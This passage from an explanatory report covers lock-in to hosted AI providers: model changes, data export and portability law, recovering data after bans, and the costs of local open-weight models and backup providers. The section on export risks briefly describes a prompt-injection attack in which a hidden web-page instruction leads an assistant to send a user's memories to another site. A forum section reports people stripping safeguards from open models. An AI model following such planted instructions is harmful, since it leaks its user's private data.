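But a snapshot doesn't keep the servers that run the model from changing. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made answers worse from several Claude models, including some that customers reached through the API. Customers who had specified an exact version were as exposed as anyone else. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of these faults affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

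A snapshot also does not cover what the provider puts around the model. Anthropic could have weakened Fable 5's answers on AI development without changing the model's name or stored weights, just as it later added a safety classifier to the same model. In Claude Code, Anthropic changed the default effort, the conversation history and the hidden instructions during the spring, while the model's name stayed the same.

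Apps can also replace a user's choice of a specific model version with a name that can refer to different versions over time. In a later update to Claude Code, Anthropic switched users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to "fable". Pro and Max subscribers were switched immediately, while Team and Enterprise customers were switched only after their organisation allowed it. Users who noticed the change could switch back with a command.

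A firm that needs steady behaviour is therefore safer calling a snapshot through the API, where it writes its own instructions and sets the reasoning effort. It still has to test the results. The translation agency could keep 50 past translations, run each source text through the model several times a month and have someone compare the new drafts with the old ones. That wouldn't reveal a 3% drop in quality, but it would show if the model had started leaving out paragraphs.

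## Taking conversations, memory and settings elsewhere

The translation agency could test another provider's model on its 50 saved translations because it had kept them itself. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for years usually store much more with the provider, including conversations, uploaded files, the assistant's notes about them and assistants they have customised. They can take most of this text with them if they leave by choice, but may get almost none of it after a ban.

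### What users can export, and where it can go

| What the user has built up | From ChatGPT | From Claude | From Gemini | Into a rival service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | ZIP with JSON files and a viewer | ZIP with JSON files | HTML or JSON | Gemini accepts ZIP files from ChatGPT and Claude |
| Uploaded files | Apparently included | Not included | Included | The user uploads them again |
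| Memory | Text the user copies | Text the user copies, and a file in the export | Text the user copies | Claude and Gemini accept pasted text |
| Custom assistants | GPTs, copied by hand | Projects, in a JSON file | Gems, in the export | The user rebuilds them |

(JSON is a text format that programs can read easily.)

ChatGPT users may wait up to seven days for their archive and then have 24 hours to download it, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* says Claude's download link also lasts 24 hours and may work only once. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* says the Gemini link lasts seven days and that users can also schedule regular exports to Dropbox or another company's storage. Scheduled exports are the safest of these options because a recent copy is already stored elsewhere if the account closes.

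An export contains only what the provider still has. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, but Gemini deletes them after 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who had used Gemini for three years without changing that setting could export only the last 18 months of chats.

Even a complete archive can be awkward to use. The writer of *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025) received a single long list of questions and answers, with no titles and nothing to show which of them belonged to the same conversation. ChatGPT's export kept that information. Google may have improved its format since, though it still provides HTML unless the user asks for JSON, as Portable AI Memory's *Google / Gemini* explains. (Portable AI Memory is a proposed common format for moving such data between assistants. Neither Google nor Anthropic supports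 it.)

Of the three services, only Gemini can import a rival's archive as conversations that the user can continue. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* sets a limit of 5 GB per file. In April 2026 Google didn't offer the import feature to work or school accounts, or to anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. People in those places could still export their chats from ChatGPT.

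Anthropic doesn't let people import their chats, even into another personal Claude account. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users upload their exported file to a new conversation, where ChatGPT can consult it. But OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says this doesn't restore the separate chats or move memories, GPTs, files or custom instructions.

*Claude lets you export your data but won't let you use it* describes a program Nick Sawinyh wrote after he changed accounts and couldn't import his old chats into Claude. The program loads the exported chats into a database on the user's own computer, which Claude can search when asked about an old decision. The search matches keywords, so specific questions work better than vague ones. The program took only about 300 lines of code, which supports Sawinyh's view that Anthropic could easily build an import feature if it wanted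 one.

Employees often can't export anything themselves. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise have no self-service export, and members of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can export their chats only if an owner has allowed it. Google gives administrators a tool for exporting employees' conversations. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, the file includes three drafts of each reply, two of which the employee may never have seen.

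### Memory, assistants and tools

An assistant's memory is a set of notes about the user that it draws on in later conversations. To move these notes, the user asks the old assistant to write them all out, then pastes the answer into the new one. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that asks for the user's own words where possible and forbids summarising. Because a model writes the list, it may still leave something out or make something up, even if it says the list is complete. Anthropic calls its import experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may drop personal details, so someone who once told ChatGPT about a nut allergy may want to check that Claude has kept it.

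This method also requires a working account, because a banned user can't ask the old assistant anything. However, Claude's ordinary export does include a file of memories, according to Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*.

Custom GPTs take more work to move. A GPT combines instructions, reference files, suggested opening questions and sometimes connections to outside services. Cal Poly, a university in California, says ChatGPT has no feature for exporting a GPT or transferring it to another account. Gies College of Business' *Illinois ChatGPT EDU Setup* recommends saving the text in each field and pasting it into a new GPT. Someone moving to a rival service can transfer the instructions and files the same way.

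Users may have to do this even if they stay, because OpenAI is replacing GPTs with plugins. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for the affected Enterprise customers. People on personal plans can keep using their existing GPTs but can no longer create new ones. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, the migration tool OpenAI is providing copies only the latest published version of a GPT, so creators with unpublished changes need to publish them first.

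Prompts are plain text and easy to copy, although they may need adjusting for the new model. But OpenAI and Google don't let customers who fine-tune a hosted model download its weights, so those customers can take only their training examples.

Connections to email, calendars and databases don't move either, because the user gave permission to one service and has to give it again to the next. A company that builds its own connection can reduce the work by using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Claude and Gemini both support it, so a company switching between them would have to set up access again but not rewrite the whole connection.

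### Getting data back after a ban

A person who leaves ChatGPT voluntarily can request the archive, check it and copy any GPTs by hand before deleting the account. OpenAI normally erases the data within 30 days. It also releases the phone number after 30 days so that the person can sign up again, unless the company disabled the account for a violation, according to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*.

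Banned Claude users can usually still export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what the export includes, depending on the violation. It also emails an export link to some people whose accounts it closes. If that link expires, they can't generate another themselves, and Anthropic advises them to contact support soon because it can't resend data it has deleted.

In practice the export can be nearly empty. Amir6, in *None-US Claude users*, describes losing a Claude account on 17 June 2026 over a suspected breach of the rule on supported countries. The export was about 235 bytes and contained a name, phone number and time zone but no conversations. Several more attempts gave the same result. Amir6 had been a customer for over two years and had saved the most important chats manually. Another suspended user, on the campaign site No AI Lockout, reported having no way to view or export old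 conversations. But one of the people suspended in October could still export his chats. It isn't clear whether Anthropic withheld the data in the first two cases or the export failed.

OpenAI users who have lost their accounts describe being referred from one channel to another when they ask for their data. The export button works only for people who can sign in, and OpenAI directs everyone else to its Privacy Portal, a website for data requests. In *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26*, a subscriber reports that the portal recognised the account as deleted or deactivated and referred them to the Help Center. Support then sent them the general instructions for exporting data. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked for years of work back after losing an account on 5 June, the day of OpenAI's wrongful suspensions. OpenAI's support account recommended the Privacy Portal and closed the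 thread.

The loss can be personal as well as commercial. In *Seeking Advice After ChatGPT Account Deactivation and Pending Privacy Request*, echoesofthought writes that they had used ChatGPT for journals, study notes and reflections during periods of poor mental health. They were still waiting for an answer to a privacy request when they posted. Some of these requests may have succeeded later, and people who get their data promptly have little reason to post about it. But OpenAI could prevent much of the confusion by including a working export link in every closure notice.

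Google's export requires signing in to a Google account. Someone whose whole account was closed could not use it, but the Antigravity users who lost only some AI services presumably still could.

A provider may keep conversations long after a banned user has lost access to them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. It has good reasons to keep evidence of abuse. But because it still has the data, it often can't refuse a legal request on the ground that the data no longer exists.

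### European rights to data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two overlapping rights. The right to portability (Article 20) lets them get a structured, machine-readable copy of the personal data they "provided" to a company and take it to a competitor. The right of access (Article 15) lets them get a copy of all the personal data the company holds about them, with some exceptions, but that copy doesn't have to be in a format another service could import.

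Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, "provided" data includes data a company observes, such as a record of someone's activity, but not conclusions it draws from that data. Article 20 therefore covers a user's prompts and uploaded files as far as they contain personal data. It also covers a memory the user dictated, such as "I'm a vegetarian". It probably doesn't cover a memory the assistant inferred, such as "seems worried about money", but the user could obtain that under Article 15.

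The user's right to model outputs is less certain. The user didn't write them, so most of them probably fall outside Article 20. Some are personal data that the user can request under Article 15. In the Nowak case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A chatbot's critique of someone's CV looks similar, but its explanation of how magnets work does not. ChatGPT and Claude export both sides of a conversation, so the distinction matters mainly when the ordinary export is unavailable.

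Article 20 also applies only to data that the company processes with the user's consent or to perform a contract. Google relies on contract to answer Gemini users' requests and on consent for memory, but on its "legitimate interests" to detect fraud and abuse. A suspended user who wants the records behind the suspension would therefore have to use Article 15, and Google could withhold details if disclosing them would infringe other people's rights.

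A ban doesn't cancel either right. Companies normally have one month to respond and can take two more for complicated requests. A request could help echoesofthought recover the journals if they live in Europe, but a freelancer with a Friday deadline needs the files sooner. The GDPR also doesn't require competitors to accept the data, so a provider can comply fully by supplying an archive that no other service will import.

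Only individuals have these rights. Business customers have to rely on the EU's Data Act, whose rules on switching cloud services have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice before a customer switches. It then normally has up to 30 days to complete the transition, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer must have at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers can charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all. They may still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

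The Act covers services that give on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink as needed, and its preamble includes software delivered over the internet. The definition doesn't mention chatbots, but a model API fits it well. A ChatGPT subscription probably does too, although a provider could argue that subscribers buy answers and never control any computing resources. Versions offered only for testing are exempt from the switching rules, so those rules may not cover some preview models.

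If the Act applies, business customers have the right to export outputs as well as inputs, which is more than Article 20 gives individuals. The right does not cover the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, which would presumably include the weights of a fine-tuned model. The provider of a software service also does not have to make the new service work like the old one. The translation agency could demand its glossaries, prompts and past drafts, but it would still need its 300 hours to adapt them.

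In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for customised services and for smaller providers, mainly under contracts made on or before 12 September 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too large to qualify as smaller providers, and their standard subscriptions aren't customised. A more serious limitation is that the switching process begins when the customer asks to leave, so it is doubtful how much the rules help a firm whose provider has already shut it out.

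In the United States, similar rights come mainly from state privacy laws. California residents can request the personal information a large business has collected about them, in a machine-readable format where feasible. The business has 45 days to reply and can extend that by another 45. California counts inferences about a person as personal information, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose them on request. But a business can leave out data it generated for security, which may include the reasons for a ban. Virginia's right to a portable copy covers only data the person provided. None of these laws gives a company the switching rights in the Data Act.

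### Moving three years of work

Suppose a freelance grant writer in Chicago has used ChatGPT Plus since late 2023 and wants to move to Gemini. The account holds 2,000 conversations, 80 memories and a custom GPT that drafts applications. The GPT has three pages of instructions, 15 reference files and a connection to a database of charitable foundations.

| Item | Planned move | After a sudden ban |
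|---|---|---|
| 2,000 conversations | Import the ZIP file into Gemini | Recover them only if a data request succeeds |
| 80 memories | Copy and check them | Write them again |
| GPT instructions | Paste them into a Gem, Gemini's equivalent | Write them again, unless a copy exists |
| 15 reference files | Upload them again | Upload them again if the originals are on the writer's computer |
| Database connection | Rebuild it | Rebuild it without seeing the old settings |
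| The old model's habits | Compare both services and adjust | Rely on memory and saved drafts |

The writer might spend one hour importing the conversations and memories, three on the Gem and eight on the database connection. Running 20 old assignments through both services and comparing the drafts, at 15 minutes each, would take another five. At $50 an hour, those 17 hours would cost $850, of which the import accounts for $50. An extra month of ChatGPT would add $20.

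The comparison is necessary because the GPT's instructions contain only part of what made it useful. The writer may have added "never exceed 200 words" because one ChatGPT model wrote too much. On a model that writes less, the same instruction could remove details that a foundation requires. The old model may also have listed each foundation's deadline first by default, so the writer never had to ask for it. Saving a few of the old model's best drafts as examples for the Gem would recover some, but not all, of this behavior.

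Staying with ChatGPT wouldn't have preserved them indefinitely either, because OpenAI switches a GPT to a similar current model when it retires the old one. A grant writer in Madrid would have had a harder move in April 2026, because Gemini's import wasn't available there. The writer could have kept the conversations as a searchable archive but couldn't have resumed them in Gemini.

### The risks of making export easy

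Chat archives contain confidential information about other people as well as the user. The grant writer's 2,000 conversations might include charities' unpublished budgets and the names of people they help. Google saves imported chats with the user's other Gemini activity and may use them to train its models, so clients who agreed to the writer using ChatGPT might object. The writer can turn off training in Gemini's settings, but should do so before uploading anything.

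Easy export also helps thieves. Someone who gets into an account for ten minutes may be able to request three years of conversations in one file, far more than they could read in that time. An attacker could also use the prompt that lists every memory, or might hide a similar instruction in a web page, hoping that the assistant will read the page and send the answer to another site. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services to reduce the risk of such theft.

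These dangers justify careful identity checks and perhaps a delay. Google waits two days before preparing an archive for people in its Advanced Protection Program, a stricter security setting for accounts at higher risk of attack. This gives the owner time to notice a request someone else made. OpenAI and Anthropic require users to sign in before downloading an archive they requested through their settings, so a stolen email link isn't enough.

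Returning data from a banned account is harder, because the provider may have closed the account after someone hijacked it. Sending the archive immediately to whoever is logged in could give the hijacker the owner's data. The provider could instead wait several days, verify the owner through a phone number or payment card registered before the suspicious activity, and leave out any material that would be dangerous to release. A user banned only for connecting from a country the provider doesn't serve would still get their journals, drafts and study notes.

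## Running open-weight models on one's own hardware

A customer who leaves ChatGPT or Claude can take conversations and notes but not the model. A downloaded open-weight model stays with its owner, which protects against most of the events described so far. But for many users it costs more than a hosted model and gives worse answers, so whether to run one depends on how much they would lose if their provider cut them off.

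### The case for a local copy

The main attraction of running a model locally is that nobody can revoke the copy. The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 couldn't disable downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7. A government could still outlaw the use of such a copy, and a court could order a company to delete it, but the model wouldn't suddenly stop working.

A local model's behaviour also stays fixed, provided that the owner keeps the same software and settings as well as the same weights.

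A local model keeps prompts and documents on the owner's machines, which matters most to organisations that may not send them elsewhere. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) gives the example of firms that build digital twins (software replicas of physical systems such as production lines). These firms' documents often contain trade secrets that they can't process in the cloud. A local model also works offline, so an engineer can use it on a ship or inside a factory's closed network.

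Companies that release open-weight models make similar arguments. Amazon (2026) released its model Ergo on 1 December and said customers had told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI". Mistral promises its customers the power to "own, customize, and control" theirs. Both companies also rent out computers that run these models, so they can earn money from customers who like the idea of control but don't want to run their own hardware.

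### What the members of r/LocalLLaMA want

The largest public discussion of local models takes place on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's Llama models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) draws on 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made there from March 2023 to January 2025. A program sorted the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers picked 23 relevant to their questions. One researcher then read and coded the posts with the most comments in those topics.

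The paper gives the size of this final sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The count of 134 posts matches the paper's breakdown of 55 posts about openness and adoption and 79 about how members build and share tools.

Many members wanted reliability. One said that unannounced API updates had broken their workflows. Another complained of wildly different answers to the same prompt, although hosted models' answers normally vary. Others cared about privacy, including someone who used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' records. Members also liked to experiment without running up a bill.

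Some members wanted a model that refused less. They called the filters on hosted models paternalistic and used modified open-weight models for horror stories and erotic role-play. They regarded the ease of removing safeguards as a benefit, though researchers who study open weights often list it as a danger.

Members complained mostly about effort and quality. Installing a local model meant piecing together instructions from several projects, and one member who had tried it called the result a "usability nightmare". Members found open-weight models weaker in general ability and in languages other than English. They also acknowledged that a hosted model was cheaper for very long documents.

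The study describes what active enthusiasts discussed but doesn't count how many held each view. People who gave up on local models had little reason to stay on the forum. The researchers left out posts only about particular consumer hardware, where complaints about prices and memory would probably have appeared. All the posts predate the bans and shutdowns of 2026, so fear of losing an account may be a more common motive now.

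### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, preferably on a graphics card. The amount is easy to calculate:

memory for weights in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release a model's weights, also called parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs 54 GB for its weights, but only 13.5 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each.

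The most capable open-weight models are far larger. Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes its newest model as "3T-class" in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the figures for it below are approximate.

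| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical model for a home computer | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. The home model fits on one card with memory left over, while Ergo would need at least 18 cards for its weights alone.

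The card needs room beyond the weights because the model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation to avoid recomputing them. A 27-billion-parameter model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, would need about 0.25 MB per token. That is 8 GB for a 32,000-token document and 25 GB for a 100,000-token one. A 32 GB card holding 13.5 GB of weights has room for the first but not the second.

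Speed depends on memory too. To write one token, the computer has to read every weight it uses. A card that reads 1,800 GB a second can read 13.5 GB of weights about 133 times a second, so it can write at most about 133 tokens a second for a single user.

A mixture-of-experts model gets around part of this limit by using only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time, and Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its 1 trillion. As *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* explains, DeepSeek V4 Flash therefore reads about as much memory per token as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, but it holds far more knowledge. The owner still needs enough memory for all the weights, because different tokens use different ones.

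### What quantisation costs in quality

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it. Four bits can represent 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can use steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.44 becomes 0.4. Two bits can represent only four values, here −0.8, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, so the same weight becomes 0.2. The file also has to record the range of each group. If it uses one 16-bit number for every 32 weights, that adds half a bit per weight, and at four bits the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 15.2 GB instead of 13.5 GB.

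The loss of quality is usually hard to notice at 8 bits, small at 4 bits, and much larger below about 3 bits. When memory is limited, a larger model at 4 bits usually beats a smaller one at 16 bits. With 24 GB available for weights, the choice is between 48 billion parameters at 4 bits and 12 billion at 16 bits. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs 142 GB at 4 bits, so a laptop with 128 GB of memory could hold it only at about 3 bits (107 GB), where the loss of quality starts to become larger.

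These are rules of thumb, and the damage varies by model and task. Lee and colleagues found that r/LocalLLaMA members often shared quantised files without any standard test of their quality. When one member compared several methods, others added results at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits, which gave everyone a better basis for choosing. The translation agency would do best to run its 50 saved translations through the exact file it plans to use. The close match between DeepInfra's rounded weights and DeepSeek's official service suggests that rounding need not change a model much.

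### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap at eight points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both estimates appear in its *Open-weight models*.

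Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs, and in October it put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

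How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores more than it improves performance on new tasks.

Amazon's comparison of Ergo with its rivals has the same pattern. The scores below are percentages, except on GDPval-AA, which has its own weighted scale.

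| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, computer tasks) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GDPval-AA (public, professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private test, coding) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
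| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test, very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

On the public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats both Claude models. On Amazon's private tests it falls well behind them, and the gap is widest on very long tasks. Amazon wrote the private tests and built Ergo, so Ergo's lead over Kimi there deserves some suspicion. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8% on the private coding test, nearly as high as Claude, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the gap between open and closed models. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on both private tests, a little over seven months after OpenAI released that model. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates.

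Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence that open-weight models are closing the gap with the top models for general work. Moonshot AI released its weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already given it 55 points on its overall index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). No model with open or promised weights had come so close to the top before.

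Mistral Large 4 is further behind. Mistral reports that in blind comparisons of answers to coding questions, people preferred Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases, but preferred Mistral's model to three other open-weight models. Mistral also reports a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the score in Amazon's table is 30.1%. Amazon may have run the test differently, or it may have tested an earlier version, since Mistral reports 28% for its preview.

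In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. They thought this was new because hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

### How far behind a home computer is

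Few people can get those results at home, because a home computer can't hold a model with a trillion parameters. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. That estimate is more than a year old, and both small and large models have improved since.

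*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best model a high-end laptop could run went from a score of about 10 to 47 on its chosen index in the two years to May 2026, doubling every 10.7 months. The laptops had barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from better models and software. A score of 20 doesn't necessarily mean twice the ability of a score of 10, however, so the comparison with Moore's law (under which computer chips double in complexity about every two years) is only a rough one.

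*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that in about 18 months a single 32 GB gaming card will run a model that matches GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model. Osman runs a company that promotes local AI and so has an interest in optimistic forecasts, but Epoch AI's earlier estimate makes this one believable. If closed models keep improving at the same pace, the gap between home and hosted models would stay about the same.

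For a buyer, the lag matters less than whether an older level of ability is good enough. If the translation agency was happy with the drafts it got from a hosted model a year and a half ago, a model running on a gaming card may now satisfy it. Small models do best on narrow tasks. Fiter and colleagues had models turn technical documents into structured descriptions of digital twins, using software to check each result and send errors back for correction. They found that models of about 20 billion parameters were good enough when given at least two rounds of correction. They ran their experiments in the cloud, so the study is better evidence for choosing a model of that size than for how well an ordinary office computer would run it.

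### When owning is cheaper

Two members of r/LocalLLaMA reached opposite conclusions about whether running models at home saves money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. The other found that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models. Both could have been right, because the $20 leaves out the price of the computer, which is no extra expense for someone who already owns it for playing games.

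For someone who has to buy the computer, the comparison depends on how much they use it. Suppose a computer with a top gaming card costs $4,000 and lasts four years, which works out to $1,000 a year. (The card alone cost just under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI.) Two hours of upkeep a month at $50 an hour add $1,200 a year. The annual fixed cost is then $2,200, whether or not anyone uses the machine.

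Suppose also that each task involves reading 8,000 tokens and writing 2,000. The computer might need 40 minutes to handle a million tokens in that proportion. If it draws 600 watts and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, that adds $0.06 per million tokens. The number of tokens at which owning becomes cheaper is

fixed yearly cost ÷ (hosted price per million tokens − electricity per million tokens)

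Amazon's Bedrock service charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, according to 杨 (2026), in *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜*. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

| Hosted model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Average for this mixture | Monthly use at which owning is cheaper | Tasks per working day |
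|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | $1 / $3 | $1.40 | 137 million tokens | 622 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $3.60 | 52 million tokens | 235 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $7.20 | 26 million tokens | 117 |

The nine-person agency would have to run 69 tasks per translator per day before its own computer became cheaper than Ergo. The table also makes the computer look better than it is, for two reasons. First, all three hosted models are much better than anything that fits on a gaming card, so the comparison is fair only for work that a small model does well. Second, providers discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a glossary. Moonshot charges $0.20 per million tokens for repeated text instead of $2, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). If 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens in each task are the same glossary, a task costs 2.5 cents instead of 3.6.

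Small hosted models can be even cheaper. The $400 quoted on r/LocalLLaMA works out at $0.05 per million tokens, less than the $0.06 the agency would pay for electricity. The member who spent only $20 presumably processed many texts at once, which saves power because the computer reads the weights from memory once for all of them. Large hosts do this all day with thousands of customers' requests, which is the main reason they can charge so little.

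Ergo itself needs a bigger machine. At 4 bits, the model's 550 GB of weights would fit on eight data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Renting them all year would cost about $140,000 at the chip price assumed earlier, before wages. To match Amazon's price, a company would have to process about 8.3 billion tokens a month, or 830,000 of the tasks above. It would also have to keep the machine busy at night and at weekends, since it pays for those hours too. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 19 such chips and probably 24 in practice. Renting 24 would cost $420,000 a year.

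Very heavy users can reach these levels, especially if they would otherwise pay Opus 5.5 prices. For everyone else, the reason to run a local model has to be privacy, stability or protection against losing access.

### Whether a backup is worth paying for

A backup is a form of insurance, and its value depends on four numbers. It pays for itself on average if

yearly risk of an interruption × loss from the interruption × share of the loss avoided > yearly cost of the backup

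In this illustrative example, an interruption would cost a firm $100,000, and a local backup would save 60% of that because it could do most of the work, though more slowly and less well. The backup costs $4,000 a year: $2,200 for the computer described above and $1,800 for three hours of testing a month. It would save $60,000 in a year with an interruption, so it is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above about 6.7% (4,000 ÷ 60,000), or one interruption every 15 years. The expected saving is $6,000 a year at a risk of 10%, but only $1,800 at 3%, which is less than the backup costs.

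The share of the loss avoided is the easiest number to overestimate. It should account for the chance that the backup fails when needed. A model that could do 75% of the work but has a one-in-five chance of failing to start avoids 60% of the loss on average. If nobody tests it and the chance of failure is three in five, that share drops to 30%, and the yearly risk has to exceed 13.3% to justify the backup.

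Firms also overestimate the loss if they forget that they could switch providers. The translation agency would lose $100,000 if its staff were idle for 28 working days, but its nine translators could move its work to another provider in just over four days, at a cost of $15,000. As long as another provider will accept the agency, it can't lose much more than $15,000, and a $4,000 backup would save money only if the yearly risk of withdrawal were above 44%. A call centre whose software answers customers all day could lose $100,000 much faster.

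No provider publishes the risk of a wrongful ban. At the invented error rate used earlier, the yearly risk is 5.8% for a firm with 60 users, below the 6.7% threshold, and 10.4% for one with 110, above it. But Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours, and many firms would lose far less than $100,000 in that time. A careful estimate would use separate risks and losses for short and long interruptions.

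### A second hosted provider

An account with another provider often gives the same protection for less money. API customers usually pay only for what they use, so keeping a spare account costs almost nothing. The main expense is adapting the prompts and testing them from time to time, which might take 20 hours a year, or $1,000. The backup model would also be better than one that runs on a gaming card. If it could prevent 75% of the loss but was unavailable in a fifth of interruptions, it would prevent 60% on average. A $1,000 backup would then be worth the money at any yearly risk of interruption above 1.7%.

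A firm that already has this account gains less from a local backup, because it needs the local model only when both providers are down. If the yearly risk of an interruption is 10% and a fifth of interruptions stop both providers, the firm loses both in 2% of years. The local model would then save an average of $1,200 a year but cost $4,000 a year. It would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of losing both providers at once were above 6.7%.

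A second hosted service is a better backup if the same event is unlikely to stop both. A mistaken ban by Anthropic has no effect on an OpenAI account, but a US government order might affect both companies. Each limited access to new models under government pressure in June 2026. A firm in Paris that used both Claude and GPT would be exposed to US government decisions through both accounts, whereas a Mistral account would be much less exposed.

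A firm can also lose both hosted models at once through less obvious connections. It may reach both through one cloud company, which could suspend the firm's account or have an outage. It may use a single service to route requests between them, or pay for both with a card that the bank blocks. A failed internet connection cuts off every hosted model. Some customers, such as companies with Chinese owners, also fall under similar rules at several providers, so a local model may be their only working backup.

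Using an open-weight model as the second hosted model is a good compromise. The firm can move it to another host if the first one stops offering it, although it can behave somewhat differently from host to host. Moonshot AI, for example, is retiring its older hosted models, the K2 series, by the end of December 2026, TrustList reports. Epoch AI lists the weights of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 as open without restrictions, so customers who depend on those models can look for another host or run them themselves. Customers of GPT-4o will have neither option when OpenAI shuts it down in January.

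The firm can also download the weights and keep them on a disk without buying a machine to run them. At 4 bits, Ergo would fit on an ordinary external drive. If every host withdrew the model, the firm could still run it on suitable rented chips, provided it had also kept the software and had someone who knew how to use it. Setting this up might take days, so a stored copy protects better against a permanent loss than a sudden one.

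### Upkeep, security and licences

The owner of a local model has to maintain the software as well as the machine. Lee and colleagues describe updates to popular programs that made local models faster but left older model files unusable. Community members responded by adopting a common file format, and one developer maintained a separate, more stable version of a popular program. A firm can avoid this kind of breakage by not updating, but then it misses security fixes.

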